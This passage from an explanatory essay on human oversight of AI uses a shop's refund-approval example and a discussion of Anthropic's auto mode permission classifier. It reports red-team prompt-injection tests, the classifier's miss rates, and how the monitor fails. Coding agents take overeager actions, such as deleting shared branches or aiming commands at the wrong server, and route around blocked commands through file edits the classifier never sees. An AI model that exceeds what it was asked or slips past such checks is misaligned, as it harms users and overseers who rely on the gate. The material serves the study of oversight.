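| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI answer and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
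| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. This recovered somewhat under half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing wrong answers, but forcing made almost no difference overall. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their study provides no particular evidence for deciding first.

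People tended to like and trust the system less in the designs where they were better at resisting wrong answers. The benefit was also larger, on average, for people who enjoy thinking hard. The simulated AI was wrong far more often than the shop's AI, which makes harmful proposals 1% of the time. An extra minute on every refund would add 17 hours a month to the manager's work, mostly on claims the AI got right, so she should use this remedy only on the claims that most need her judgement.

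Deciding first also gives the owner a running record of the manager's own figures to compare with the AI's proposals.

### Test cases and practice

If a shop plants bad proposals only once, it learns how alert the manager was that month. If it plants some every month and tells her afterwards which ones she missed, it can notice when her catch rate falls, and she gets the correction that people need to keep a skill. This takes up her time, someone has to invent realistic fakes, and she may resent the tests if she thinks the owner is trying to trick her.

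Test cases won't keep her practised at deciding, though, since she still only judges proposals. She also needs to decide some ordinary claims that come with no proposal. This uses a little of the time the AI saves, but the shop keeps someone who can take over if the software fails and who can train her successor.

### Letting a second AI say no

In auto mode, the second AI that stands in for the user is a model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

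Claude Code first lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and those the user has specifically allowed. It then lets through edits to files in the project. The classifier reviews the rest, including most commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

For each action, Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out whatever the agent has read, so instructions hidden on a web page can't influence the classifier directly.

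The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or skip safeguards on systems that other people use. The user's words count as permission only if they are specific. If someone asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a project) and the agent starts deleting them from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

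The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving actions manually, or the program stops if no user is present.

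In the main field result, serious unrequested harm was less common in flagged sessions in auto mode (2.4%) than in those under manual approval (6.3%). "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, about as bad as deleting records from a live database, and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested. These figures don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, and the comparison could mislead if the safety system flagged sessions differently in the two modes.

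Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's latest models with hidden instructions and never succeeded in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even when the models ran without permission checks, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

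These results are all about coding, so they are weaker evidence for extending auto mode to most Claude apps, where an agent might book travel or answer email. Even for coding, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How a 7% miss rate can become 81%

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test in April 2026, missing 81% of the actions it should have blocked. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the possible damage or the risk was not. For example, a user might ask an agent to remove old test servers without saying which ones are old. The test covered the 253 actions the agent took on these requests that changed something.

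| Test | What the classifier faced | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, after strengthening | Artificial attacks on coding work | 7% |
| Anthropic's 1,053 testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's internal cases | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions that followed vague requests | 81% |

Much of the difference comes from the cases, because an obviously dangerous command is easier to recognise than a reasonable command aimed at the wrong server. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different. The 17% is also imprecise, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

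They also counted actions that the classifier never saw. About 37% of the 253 were edits to project files, which auto mode lets through because people can review and reverse them. When a command the agent expected to use was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Anthropic would say those edits are recoverable, which is true if someone reviews them before they take effect elsewhere.

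The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it evaluated. It blocked about 30% of those it should have blocked and 32% of those it should have allowed, so it was no better at picking out bad actions than the careless manager who refuses 13 proposals at random. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the current version may do better.

Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant by "old". The testers rarely caught the commands that the classifier missed, but they were working on someone else's project. It might therefore make sense to leave plainly dangerous commands to the classifier and send vague ones to whoever made the request.

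### Whose rules does the second AI apply?

One answer is that people keep control in auto mode because they set its limits. According to Anthropic's settings guide, users can ban an action, require Claude Code to ask before taking it, or describe in plain English what the classifier should block. They can also review recent blocks and tell the agent to try again. If a user used to approve every prompt without reading it, the agent's actions may now depend more on what she asked for, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires.

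The other answer is that control moves to whoever writes the rules, which for most users is probably Anthropic. Anthropic writes the instructions for deciding what a user has authorised, and users can't edit them. It also sets the default rules and can change them with a new release. When Anthropic explained how it had built auto mode, it said the default rules blocked pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares. According to the settings guide, auto mode now allows this by default. Users who want to be asked first can add a rule, but only if they know they need one.

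An employer can also add rules that its staff can't delete, though an exception that a programmer adds can override the less strict ones. Claude Code will also draft settings for a user, so even the rules for her AI may come to her as an AI's proposal. It bases the draft on her project and the commands that the agent has recently run there. She must accept or discard the draft as a whole, but can edit it afterwards.

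The right answer depends on what the user did before. Someone who read every prompt has handed over decisions she was really making, while someone who clicked through without reading had little control to lose and gains some protection. Either can take back some control by reading the rules and changing those she disagrees with. The shop's owner should do the same with any second AI that checks refunds, since the company that sold her the software won't know which of her customers deserve the benefit of the doubt.

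### The shop, redesigned

Suppose the owner uses fixed rules to sort the month's 1,000 proposals. The manager gets 150 of them: all rejections, all payments over £50, and any claim that mentions an injury, comes from a frequent claimant or is flagged by a second AI. The shop pays another 300 at once because they meet the owner's rule for unopened parcels under £20. The remaining 550 are small damage claims, which the shop pays after a two-day hold.

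Assume that seven of the ten harmful proposals reach the manager and that she catches 80% of them. Of the other three, one involves an empty parcel, and nobody stops it. The other two are small damage claims, and the hold gives the shop time to stop one of them, perhaps because the same photograph turns up in another claim.

| Route | Proposals | Harmful | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
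| The manager decides | 150 | 7 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Paid at once under the owner's rule | 300 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paid after a two-day hold | 550 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

For each of her 150 claims, the manager first sees the customer's letter, the photograph and the order, and enters the remedy she thinks is right. The screen then shows the AI's proposal and one alternative, with a reason for each. She can keep her own answer, switch to either of those two or ask the customer for more evidence. If she doesn't answer within two days, the claim goes to a clerk.

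At three minutes each, these claims take her seven and a half hours. Twenty planted cases add an hour. To stay practised on ordinary cases, she also spends two and a half hours deciding 50 random claims from the other 850 before seeing what the AI proposed. Reviewing the rules and averages takes another hour. The total is 12 hours instead of nearly 17.

| Arrangement | Harmful refunds and rejections that get through |
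|---|---|
| She confirms all 1,000 and catches 80% | 2.0 |
| She confirms all 1,000 but can properly assess only 300 | 7.6 |
| She confirms all 1,000 and catches 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Redesign, and she catches 80% of those she sees | 3.4 |
| Redesign, and she catches 59.6%, as Yan's participants did | 4.8 |
| Redesign, and she catches 13.6% | 8.0 |

A manager who caught 80% of everything at fifty proposals a day would be better than the redesign, but the experiments give little reason to expect that catch rate. The redesign should also make the manager's job easier to do well. Nearly 5% of the proposals she sees are now harmful, up from 1%, and about 16% are bad if the planted cases are counted. She also has fewer chances to refuse an honest customer's claim by mistake. If she did so as often as Yan's participants refused necessary actions, it would happen about eight times a month instead of 58.

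If she catches only 13.6%, though, the redesign hardly helps. The benefit also depends on the sorting. If only three of the harmful proposals reached her, and the hold still stopped just one, 6.6 would get through even if she caught 80% of those she saw.

Her random sample will probably miss all the harmful proposals that bypass her in a given month. It is more useful for detecting a general bias, since a £3 gap should begin to show in the averages within a month or two.

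The owner will have to keep changing the sorting rules, because fraudsters can learn them. Once they discover that claims over £50 go to a person, they will ask for £49.
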